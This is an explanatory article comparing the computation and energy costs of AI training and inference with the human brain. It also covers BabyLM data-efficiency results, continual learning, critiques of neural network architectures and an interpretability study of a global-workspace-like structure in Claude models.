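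These large figures are extrapolated from experiments whose biggest transformer had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers, either. But the dependence on scale probably holds beyond this one set of experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, researchers from the University of Chicago found that the largest algorithmic advances historically took a lot of computation to develop and confirm.

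If this is right, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. As companies train larger mixture-of-experts transformers, the models' advantage over an LSTM seems to grow by 63% a year, while their advantage over a dense transformer stays constant at twofold. Past rates may therefore overstate how much a developer can gain from new algorithms without a larger computer.

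### Longer reasoning uses up some of the savings

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more tokens. Qwen 3 32B, for example, wrote about eleven times as many tokens per problem as per conversational reply, so each problem took proportionally more operations even though the network was the same. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the move to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training would have.

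Whether that saves computation depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten times as much training would take another 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If reasoning adds 6,400 tokens to each answer, it adds 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP per answer, and after about 42 billion answers it will have used more computation than the extra training. A service that gave a billion answers a day would reach that number in six weeks.

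The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this makes reasoning a lasting economic burden, because a developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so an answer that needs expensive reasoning now may soon be cheap. Both can be right if users keep moving on to harder problems.

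More reasoning doesn't always help. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested coding agents on five software tasks with different instructions and levels of thinking effort. On most of the tasks, the agents nearly always succeeded at every level of effort. On one, agents given only the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. More structured instructions helped about as much as extra thinking, raising the success rate to 99.6% across all levels of effort.

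### Falling prices and rising bills

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, which depends on both the price of tokens and how many tokens models use to reason. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5 to 10 times a year. It fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for software bugs was 4.7-fold, but it was based on so few models that prices might not have fallen at all.

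Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a better score needs a hundred times as much of it, the best score costs ten times as much. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the team held the cost of the run constant.

The same task can cost far more with one model than with another. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese open model. A company that can get acceptable work from GLM would pay about 1/150 as much.

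Researchers disagree about whether completed tasks are becoming cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls by a factor of 13 each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token, adjusted for model quality, fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. An early version also reported a fall in the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result because the data are consistent with either a fall or a rise.

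Zhu's results don't refute Epoch AI's. He estimates how prices relate to quality across the whole market, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance. Only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options appear in his task data. He also had to use token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month, so he couldn't see whether a model had started using fewer tokens. A buyer who switches to the best offer every few months may see prices fall much faster than one who stays with the same model, since the price of an existing model rarely changes.

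The AI safety organization Redwood Research asked how long a task models could complete if the AI had to cost less than a fixed fraction of what a person would cost. Task length grew just as fast with that limit as without it. But the long tasks that models complete may be unusually cheap, so this doesn't show that a typical long task has become affordable.

### From prices to energy

Prices can fall without any change in energy use. In the earlier coding agent example, the tokens cost about 75 times as much as the electricity, so a company could halve its price by accepting a lower profit while using the same amount of electricity. Competition seems to have lowered some prices this way. On the mathematics problems, prices fell 11.7-fold a year when the comparison included closed models, but only 4.7-fold a year among open models, which any company can run and sell.

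Prices for different kinds of token are also a poor guide to energy use. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, output made up 3.6% of the tokens at low effort but 54% of the bill. Couch's estimates for coding agents divide energy between kinds of token in proportion to such prices, so they would be wrong if a seller charged more for output than output's energy use justified.

To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used only open models and adjusted for the falling price of hardware. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA-Diamond. This estimate applies only to the models that offered the best value. Across all open models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score showed no clear decline after the same adjustment.

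A measurement based on power gives a lower rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2025), which found that better models raised accuracy per watt 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 with the hardware held constant, or about 1.8-fold a year. Accuracy per watt isn't quite the same as the energy needed for a fixed score, but it doesn't depend on what companies charge.

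If chips improve by 40% a year and those gains multiply with the gains from better algorithms, the energy for a fixed task would fall as follows. The sixfold gap is the earlier estimate of the difference in energy use between a coding agent and a programmer's brain.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Combined with chips | Years to close a 6-fold gap | Years to a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times | 5.3 | 13.7 |
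| 1.8 times (from power) | 2.5 times | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 times (from prices) | 4.2 times | 1.2 | 3.2 |

For training a model to a fixed level of performance, the central estimate of a sixfold improvement per year would give a combined gain of 8.4 times. The range of 1 to 50 times per year would give combined gains of 1.4 to 70 times.

The gains may not multiply so neatly, because different improvements can save the same energy. For the 70-billion-weight model, serving a hundred users in one batch cuts the energy per token by a factor of 29, and speculative decoding cuts it by a factor of 2.9 for one user. Multiplying these predicts a factor of 83, but using both gives a factor of only about 25, less than batching alone. Some gains also appear in both rates, such as low-precision numbers, which can count as an improvement in software or in chips.

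A mixture of experts can also change which hardware improvements matter. With a hundred users, gpt-oss-120b uses about four times as much energy to read its weights as to do its arithmetic. Better memory would therefore save much more energy than a chip with perfectly efficient arithmetic, which would save less than a fifth of the total.

The table also assumes that the agent uses the same number of tokens for the same work. If token use per task instead grows 2.5-fold a year because developers make agents reason longer and check their work more often, the energy per task won't fall under the rate based on power.

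## Why does learning cost a machine so much more than a person?

Training Grok 4, the largest model with a published estimate, took about 90,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in its first twenty years. The computers used about a hundred times as much energy per operation as the brain does, and they performed about 800 times as many operations. The energy is small when divided among millions of users. The number of examples needed for training is the harder problem, because many skills don't have that many examples.

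### The energy of one training run

A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip does 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule at its peak, so that much arithmetic would take at least 100,000 megawatt-hours.

Epoch AI estimates that the whole Grok 4 training run used 310 gigawatt-hours. It started with 246 million hours of H100 time at 700 watts, roughly doubled the power to cover the other equipment, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and assumed that the site draws three-quarters of its maximum power on average. xAI's public statements about the run were vague, so the true figure could be quite different. Zador and colleagues put a typical frontier run at around 50 gigawatt-hours, which would still supply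 14,000 brains for twenty years. But the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so some undisclosed runs are probably larger than Grok 4's by now.

By Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in twenty years, or 50 trillion per joule. Grok 4's training run performed about 0.45 trillion per joule, counting all the site's power. The 90,000-fold gap in energy is the product of a factor of about 110 in energy per operation and a factor of about 800 in the number of operations. If chips' energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the first factor would be eliminated in about fourteen years. If the computation needed to train a model to a given level keeps falling sixfold a year, better algorithms would eliminate the second in about four years, though only for a model no more capable than Grok 4.

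Ostrovsky reports that the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of the research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same was true of xAI, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 gigawatt-hours.

A large language model, however, knows something about far more subjects than any one person does. If Grok 4 could replace the knowledge of a thousand specialists in different fields, the comparison would be with all of their brains, and its final training run took about 90 times as much energy as those brains used while the specialists grew up. That number is only an illustration, since the specialists can also do many things that Grok 4 can't.

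In a comparison much more favorable to machines, Olin-Ammentorp finds that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. He counts the whole body's 100 watts because the body helps gather the information a person learns from. That comes to 22 megawatt-hours, enough to train such a model on about 600 billion tokens at Grok 4's efficiency. The brain alone uses 4.4 megawatt-hours, enough for about 120 billion tokens. Even by the whole-body count, training Grok 4 took as much energy as 14,000 people use in 25 years.

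### More computation than a lifetime

Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP by age thirty. Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much. The table shows how this ratio changes with the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Total over 30 years (FLOP) | Grok 4's training as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
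| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1/2,000 |

Training Grok 4 therefore took more computation than a brain performs in a human lifetime, even at the top of Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. If his range is right, whatever Grok 4 lacks compared with a thirty-year-old must come from the learning method, the data or the design of the network, not from too little computation in training.

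This argument fails if the brain does much more computation than Carlsmith estimates, and he is less sure of his figures for learning than of those for signalling. The argument also doesn't account for memory. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, far more than the models described so far have weights, and a network may need to be large to learn well from few examples.

A forum post, *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, draws a much bolder conclusion from the same comparison. It predicts that networks like today's will never match people in every field, however much data they get, because the brain uses a radically different learning algorithm. It also predicts that this algorithm would fit into a handful of scientific papers and would run on ordinary chips within ten years of publication. The post's author gives the prediction about the papers a probability of "at least 10%" and deliberately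 leaves out some of the technical reasoning. One commenter objects that hardware is still behind, because each neuron has thousands of connections and a transistor has only a few. Counting connections is a poor way to measure a chip, which can use the same transistors for billions of operations a second, but the number of connections does matter for memory.

### A child's words and a machine's

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). That makes 24 to 84 million words by the age of twelve, including overheard speech. Meta's Llama 2, a language model from 2023, trained on 2 trillion tokens. At two tokens per word, that is a trillion words, more than 10,000 times as many as a twelve-year-old has heard. Reading for two hours a day at 250 words a minute would add only about 11 million words a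 year to the child's total.

The brain does far more computation per word, however. If a person hears 100 million words in twenty years, their brain does 6 × 10^15 FLOP per word by Carlsmith's central estimate. Training a model with 100 billion weights takes about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP per word, 5,000 times less. The comparison is loose because most of the brain's computation has nothing to do with language. But it suggests that machines might be able to learn from fewer words if they did more computation on each.

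According to Olin-Ammentorp, the standard training method is a brute-force one that adjusts all of a model's weights on all the available data, while the brain changes only the regions involved in a particular experience. He adds that nobody has found an effective way to select which of a large language model's weights to update.

### What evolution contributed

A newborn's brain already has useful structure. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* credits 500 million years of evolution for how easily animals learn, and points out that no AI system can stalk an antelope or spin a web. Zador and colleagues note that the visual cortex has cells that detect edges before an animal learns any particular task. Developers, by contrast, usually start a new network with random weights. On this view, the person's 3.5 megawatt-hours cover only the last stage of a training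 process that began with evolution.

The genome limits how much evolution can pass on. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 750 megabytes. Olin-Ammentorp's lowest estimate of what the brain's synapses store is 59 terabytes, nearly 80,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to list the strength of each synapse, but it can specify which kinds of neurons connect to which, and how experience changes those connections. The Transmitter calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. The genome can't contain a vocabulary either, since a child can learn whatever language the people nearby speak.

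Evolution's contribution could still have been large despite the small genome, because finding a good set of rules can take an enormous search even if the rules fit in a few hundred megabytes. Nobody knows how much computation repeating that search would take. The evolution objection is a good reason not to treat 3.5 megawatt-hours as all the energy behind human learning. It doesn't show that machines will always need trillions of words, because a developer who found an equally good starting point could copy it into every later model. Zador and colleagues propose searching for compact rules that would generate a network's initial weights, and they expect this to take five to ten years.

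### What the senses contribute

Children also see, touch and move, which gives them much more data than words do. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries ten bits a second, a rough assumption, and a child is awake twelve hours a day, two eyes deliver about 160 terabytes in the child's first four years. The Transmitter puts GPT-4's training text at dozens of terabytes, so by this measure a four-year-old has received more data than the model.

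Most visual input is repetitive, though, and children born blind still learn to speak, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words. How children use their experience may matter more. Zador and colleagues give the example of "heavy", a word a child hears after months of picking things up. A language model has only the words that tend to appear near "heavy".

### Training on 100 million words

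The BabyLM Challenge tests how much a machine can learn from a childhood's worth of text. Researchers have competed every year since 2023 to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the challenge as having both scientific and practical aims, since methods that work on little text might also make it cheaper to train on large amounts of text.

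In the first year, about 56% of the supplied text was transcribed or scripted speech, such as conversations and film subtitles. About 40% came from sources meant or suitable for children. The tests covered three abilities:

- BLiMP, a test of grammar, gives the model pairs of sentences that differ slightly and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability.
- GLUE tests language understanding, after some extra training on each task.
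- MSGS tests whether a model prefers grammatical rules to superficial ones. In one task, every training sentence with an adjective also contains the word "the", and the test sentences separate the two to show which pattern the model learned.

The winner, ELC-BERT, scored 0.74 overall, ahead of 0.71 for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which had trained on about 10,000 times as much text. But ELC-BERT's lead depended on MSGS, where it scored 0.47 to Llama 2's 0.26. It scored lower on GLUE, 0.78 to 0.84, and without MSGS Llama 2 would have finished slightly ahead. On BLiMP, the best entries came within about 3% of human scores. The results are good evidence that a machine can learn most English grammar from 100 million words, but not that ELC-BERT could do the other things people use Llama 2 for.

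ELC-BERT also went through its text more than 450 times, so it processed about 44 billion words in total. The version trained on 10 million words made over 2,000 passes and scored 0.66. The winners needed less data partly because they used more computation on each word, which helps when text is scarce but doesn't save energy per word.

Changes to the network helped most. ELC-BERT combined several refinements of the transformer and let each layer use the outputs of all earlier layers. Some teams did well by training on shorter passages or using distillation. Another team cut its training text into chunks and recombined them in 40 different ways, which worked better than training on the same text 40 times. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which presents easy material before hard material, but it mostly didn't help.

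The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. For 2025, the organisers limited training to ten passes through the data, because dozens or hundreds of repetitions don't resemble childhood and favour teams with more computers. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no 2025 entry in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT trained under the same limit. The best entry scored 58.4 on language tasks, while the best version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0. Entries in the 10-million-word track did beat it, with a top score of 58.3 against 57.3. One of the better methods in that track concentrated training on the words that were hardest for the model to predict.

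Extra kinds of experience have helped less than the comparison with children suggests. In 2024, no entry beat the organisers' image-and-text models. The only image-and-text entry in 2025 also scored lower, perhaps because the organisers supplied the images in a form that was hard to use. Charpentier and colleagues also let models learn from a teacher's feedback. The winning model wrote endings to stories, and a larger model graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. The winning model scored 54.4 on language tasks, barely above the organisers' 54.1 and below the best models that learned only from text.

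The most important limitation is in learning new tasks. Large language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing any weights, an ability called in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues found that 100 million words were too few for this ability to develop reliably. They cite research showing that the parts of a network needed for it appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least twelve times the BabyLM limit. So a model trained on about as many words as a child hears may learn grammar well but still lack the ability to learn quickly, which matters more for general intelligence. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when someone breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

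*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) keeps the challenge's limit of 100 million words and adds a multilingual track.

### One model, many users

Developers can copy a trained model, so the energy used to train it can be divided among all its users. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If a model that took as much energy to train as Grok 4 served that many people, each user's share would be 310 watt-hours, which a brain uses in fifteen and a half hours. Counting the whole development effort, at four times the energy of training alone, raises each share to what a brain uses in about two and a half days.

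If the developer replaced the model after a year, each user's share of the final run would be 0.85 watt-hours a day, about as much as two or three chatbot prompts use. With only 10 million users, each user's share would total 31 kilowatt-hours, the energy a brain uses in 65 days. Once the model has about 90,000 users, the training energy per user falls below the 3.5 megawatt-hours a brain uses by age twenty.

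The amount of energy training uses is therefore not much of an obstacle to general intelligence in skills that many people want. The price of that energy isn't much of an obstacle either. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, electricity made up $25 million to $62 million of the estimated $490 million cost of training Grok 4.

Copying a trained machine helps much less with skills that only one person or company needs. A new employee learns how an office works, which customers are difficult and why last year's plan failed. There are perhaps a few hundred examples to learn these things from, and no other buyer of the machine would share the cost of learning them. To do this work as a person does, a machine would have to learn it on the job.

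### Why new learning erases old learning

Continual learning means continuing to learn from new experience without losing earlier skills. This is difficult for neural networks because the same weights support many skills. If training switches entirely to new material, the network may quickly lose old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

This can happen even in a network with two weights, which multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the products. Suppose it has learned to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), with both weights at 1. A training program then teaches it to answer 0 when the inputs are (1, 0). Only the first weight affects that answer, so the program lowers that weight to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The network now gets the new example right but answers 1 to the old one. Training on the two examples together would find weights of 0 and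 2, which get both right.

The brain seems to avoid much of this by using two memory systems. Zador and colleagues describe how the hippocampus records episodes after one or a few exposures, while the cortex learns slowly from many exposures. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent episodes, so the cortex can absorb them gradually alongside what it has already learned.

Engineers can do something similar by mixing old examples into the new training data. If they use nine old examples for every new one, training takes ten times as much computation, and they have to keep the old data. They can also limit changes in the weights that matter most for old skills, or freeze the network and train a small set of extra weights for each new task. Both methods protect old skills but limit how much the network can newly learn, and a separate set of weights for each task makes it harder to combine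 what the network has learned.

In October 2026, Zador and colleagues wrote that most AI systems in use still learn nothing after training ends, despite active research on continual learning. A self-driving car that meets an unusual junction, for example, learns from it only after its maker has pooled data from the whole fleet and sent out an update. They expect better tests of continual learning within five years, and systems that accumulate knowledge for years without getting worse in ten to twenty. They are arguing for more research based on neuroscience, which gives them some reason to emphasise the gap, but they also warn that long-range forecasts like this one tend to be too cautious.

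### Why a model doesn't learn from each user

Energy isn't the main obstacle here either. Training a 70-billion-weight model once on 100,000 tokens from a user's working day would take 4.2 × 10^16 FLOP, or about 26 watt-hours at Grok 4's efficiency. Mixing in nine old examples for every new one would raise that to 260 watt-hours, a little over half of what a brain uses in a day. But one pass may teach the model very little, because networks often need to be trained on a fact many times in different forms before they can use it.

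Giving each user a personal version of the model would also increase the energy needed to run it, because batching works only when users share the same weights. If each of a hundred users had a different set, the chip would have to fetch every set separately, and the energy per token would rise almost thirtyfold. A small set of personal weights added to a shared model would avoid most of this increase, but it could store less.

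A model that changed every day would also be harder to test, since any update could damage a skill or safeguard. Users could also deliberately teach it something harmful. Developers therefore usually keep the weights fixed and give the model notes, searchable documents or a longer prompt instead. Zador and colleagues call these workarounds, because the network learns nothing from them. A company can also collect many users' experiences and train the next version on them. Everyone still shares one model, but users may wait months for it to learn from their experiences, and the training data must exclude anything customers want to keep private.

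## Does the network itself need a different organisation?

During training, today's networks develop some of the organisation that critics say they lack, without anyone designing it. Other designs can save a lot of computation or memory, but no experiment has shown that they give a machine an ability ordinary networks could never learn. The critics' predictions have held up best for physical skills and for learning while in use.

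### A claim about cost and a claim about limits

When critics say that today's networks lack an organising layer to coordinate perception, memory, goals and planning, they could mean either of two things. Let *C* be the least computation with which a given kind of network can learn and use an ability:

**Efficiency claim: *C* is finite for today's networks, but much smaller for better-organised ones**

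**Possibility claim: for some human ability, no amount of computation is enough for today's networks**

If only the efficiency claim is true, better chips help, but they can't provide an ability that no amount of computation gives. The possibility claim is also much harder to establish, because a failed test shows only that one network failed with the training it had. A single success refutes the claim for the ability tested.

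### What critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design with six modules in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts how each possible action would change that state, a cost module scores how undesirable each predicted state is, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest score. A robot reaching for a cup would compare the predicted results of several movements before making one. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the rest for the task at hand.

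LeCun has argued that language models can't work this way and will fail at long tasks because their errors accumulate. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and nothing later can bring it back:

**Chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right = (1 − *e*)^*n***

If a model averages one error per thousand tokens and can't correct any of them, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. But models can often correct their errors. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, read the error message and try again. The agents in the 15-day software project described earlier produced 10 million output tokens and still delivered the package.

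His related prediction, that networks trained mainly on text will be poor at acting in the physical world, has held up better. In October 2026, Zador and colleagues wrote that no existing system could crack an egg, separate the yolk from the white and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They think networks need to learn by predicting the results of their own actions. They also think engineers should design a robot's body and controller together, because springy limbs and sensitive fingertips can reduce what the controller has to do. They accept that scaling up today's designs may well bring further gains.

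Other critics start from how the mind is organised. Since the 1980s, researchers have built cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, programs in which separate memories and skills share a small working memory while rules choose the next step. Global workspace theory describes the brain in a similar way. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to the psychologist Bernard Baars. In his account, specialised processors for vision, language or movement work separately and unconsciously until one piece of information enters a shared workspace that they can all read. A network without a workspace should therefore do well at separate skills but badly at combining them in new ways.

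Kurshan (2023), in *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, argues that efforts to achieve general intelligence and to reduce energy use both lack system design. Kurshan wants engineers to design the subsystems and hardware together, and considers it very risky to leave important abilities to emerge on their own. The paper's main example of waste is AlphaGo, which drew about 170 kilowatts during its Go matches in 2016, or 8,500 times the power of its opponent's brain. The paper also repeated predictions that the computing cost of each new model would reach the size of the US economy around 2027. Those predictions now look far too high, since the estimated cost of training Grok 4 was less than a fifty-thousandth of that amount.

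The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks networks need to work with symbols, the variables and rules of ordinary programming. In a 1998 experiment, he trained networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, a network trained this way tends to answer 1110, because it has never had to produce a 1 in the last place. The rule "output equals input" works for any digit. Marcus predicted that networks would keep failing on cases unlike their training data. Large models fail this way much less often than small ones, partly because they were trained on many more kinds of cases. They can also write and run a program when they need an exact rule, which is close to the mixture of networks and symbols that Marcus recommended. Kurshan counted GPT-4 as a hybrid when it used the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha.

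François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, favours systems that solve a new puzzle by searching for a short program that reproduces all the examples, with a neural network guiding the search. If the program needs six building blocks and there are 50 to choose from each time, there are 50^6, or about 16 billion, possible programs. If the network narrows each choice to five, about 16,000 remain. Chollet expected models that only recall patterns to fail on unfamiliar puzzles, and early language models did. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with the prediction that language models in general would fail. But Chollet has also described long written reasoning as a kind of program search, so the result may support his account of what a solver has to do. In his account, the organisation that networks lack mainly saves computation, because checking all 16 billion programs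 would also find the answer.

### Arguments that size will never be enough

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, says that networks' fixed input and output layers make it "absolutely impossible" for them to connect to systems they weren't meant to use. But a fixed output layer can produce any text, including the commands that coding agents use. He also says that any change to a network's structure means training it again from scratch, but developers now routinely add a small set of new weights to a finished model and train only those.

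He also objects that training needs a differentiable objective, meaning a score that changes smoothly as the weights change, and that many tasks don't have one. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model tries several answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score can be as simple as 1 if a piece of code passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

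Sublime's most general argument is that repeated rounds of training bring smaller and smaller gains, so the gains must eventually stop. He assumes that gains shrink this way instead of deriving it, and it wouldn't show how capable a network could become before they stop. AlphaGo Zero, one of his own examples, surpassed every human player before it stopped improving. His stronger example is AlphaStar, a network that played the video game StarCraft II. It beat top players but couldn't adapt to maps it hadn't trained on, which even weak human players do easily.

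Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that general intelligence can't emerge from current networks at any scale. Bui separates the computational substrate, which carries out the operations, from the architectural organisation, which gives them meaning and structure. On this view, more efficient chips improve only the substrate. Bui calls a network a static function approximator because its weights and structure don't change after training and a separate program does the learning.

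Supporters of networks sometimes reply with the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function *g* over a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error *ε* above zero, a large enough network *f* exists such that:

**|*f*(x) − *g*(x)| ≤ *ε* for every input x in that range**

Bui rightly objects that the theorem doesn't explain how to find such a network or show whether a fixed function can capture intelligence. But the paper's own appeal to the "no free lunch" result is no stronger. That result implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, which applies equally to brains. Brains manage well because the problems they meet aren't a random sample of all possible ones.

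The word "static" also applies only to the weights. A language model's internal activity changes with every token, and its earlier output becomes part of the input for the next one. Bui's claim is hard to test because it concerns "genuine understanding" and doesn't name a task that a network without such understanding would fail. The best evidence for the claim is that deployed networks still learn little or nothing lasting from the tasks they perform.

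### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is the best-known case against designing intelligence by hand. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually did better.

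Go is one of Sublime's clearest examples. He writes that AlphaGo learned from 30 million moves in 160,000 human games before it began playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger. DeepMind, which built both, reported that AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games over 40 days. At the two hours a game that Sublime assumes, that would be 6,600 years of continuous play. Sublime gives much higher figures of almost 200 million games and 44,750 years.

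AlphaGo Zero refuted the idea that a machine needs human knowledge to master Go, but it needed hundreds of times as much practice as a human champion. Sutton's argument is strong against the possibility claim but weaker against the efficiency claim, because it assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper. It is weakest where practice is slow or dangerous. A robot learning to handle eggs, for example, can't make millions of attempts in a month, as a program can at Go.

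The bitter lesson is compatible with some designs being better than others. Gundlach and colleagues found that the older LSTM design needed 8 to 29 times as much computation as a transformer to reach the same performance. The transformer is organised differently, but it has no rules of grammar or facts about the world built in. Sutton objects to building in that kind of content, so a general design that learned its own division of labour would be consistent with his argument.

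### A workspace that developed in training

If organisation can emerge from training, researchers should be able to find it inside a trained network. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports something like a global workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. The team measured how a tiny change to the list at one layer would alter the final layer, both for that token and for later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

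**J = average of (change at the final layer ÷ change at this layer)**

*J* is a table of numbers called a Jacobian, so the team named the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Multiplying a layer's list by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A high score means the layer's current state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Each token has its own direction in the space of possible lists. The team calls the set of combinations of a few of these directions, usually up to 25, the J-space.

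Sonnet 4.5 completed the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the phrase nor the answer, but it ranked high in the J-lens at the middle layers. The team then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant". For example, if the list contained 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.2 of the "ant" direction, it would now contain 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6.

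In a set of 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To check that the J-space was responsible, the team found each middle concept by another method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They then swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

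| What the team swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The part inside accounted for only 10% to 15% of the concept's variance, so most of this effect came from a small share of the network's activity.

The same J-space content can also serve several purposes, as workspace theory requires. When the team replaced "France" with "China", the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent with China's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens doesn't capture them well.

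Routine work does not seem to need the J-space. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and changed "Spanish" to "French" in its J-space. The model said the passage was French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The team also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for the words the model was about to say. With the largest range, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification were hardly affected. Translation, summaries and analogies got much worse.

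Anthropic's summary slightly overstates the result when it says that Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions" in these tests. Claude's performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could keep in writing what it would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

### How much like a workspace is it?

Anthropic employs the researchers, trained the models and invited the published commentaries, so independent checks matter. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, reports in his commentary reproducing the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Nanda is convinced that language models have a working memory for intermediate results. He is less sure of some details of its structure and takes no strong position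 on whether it resembles a global workspace.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study AI consciousness consider the evidence strong that some of the model's representations are unusually available for reasoning and report, but they see only early signs that these form one unified system. Arithmetic and creative writing, for example, might make representations available through unrelated mechanisms. Part of the evidence is also somewhat circular, because the J-lens selects directions that affect the model's output in many contexts, so their wide influence is unsurprising. The J-lens can also miss concepts that may have no single token, such as "sheepdog".

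Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, are more enthusiastic. They call the finding a landmark because nothing in the model's original design or training required a workspace. They have some stake in the result, and they worked with Anthropic's team and suggested several of the experiments. They also list important differences from the brain: the model has no body, no lasting memory of events, and no activity when it has nothing to process. Gurnee and colleagues add that a transformer has no clearly separate modules for a workspace to connect, and that information travels through the layers in one direction instead of circulating.

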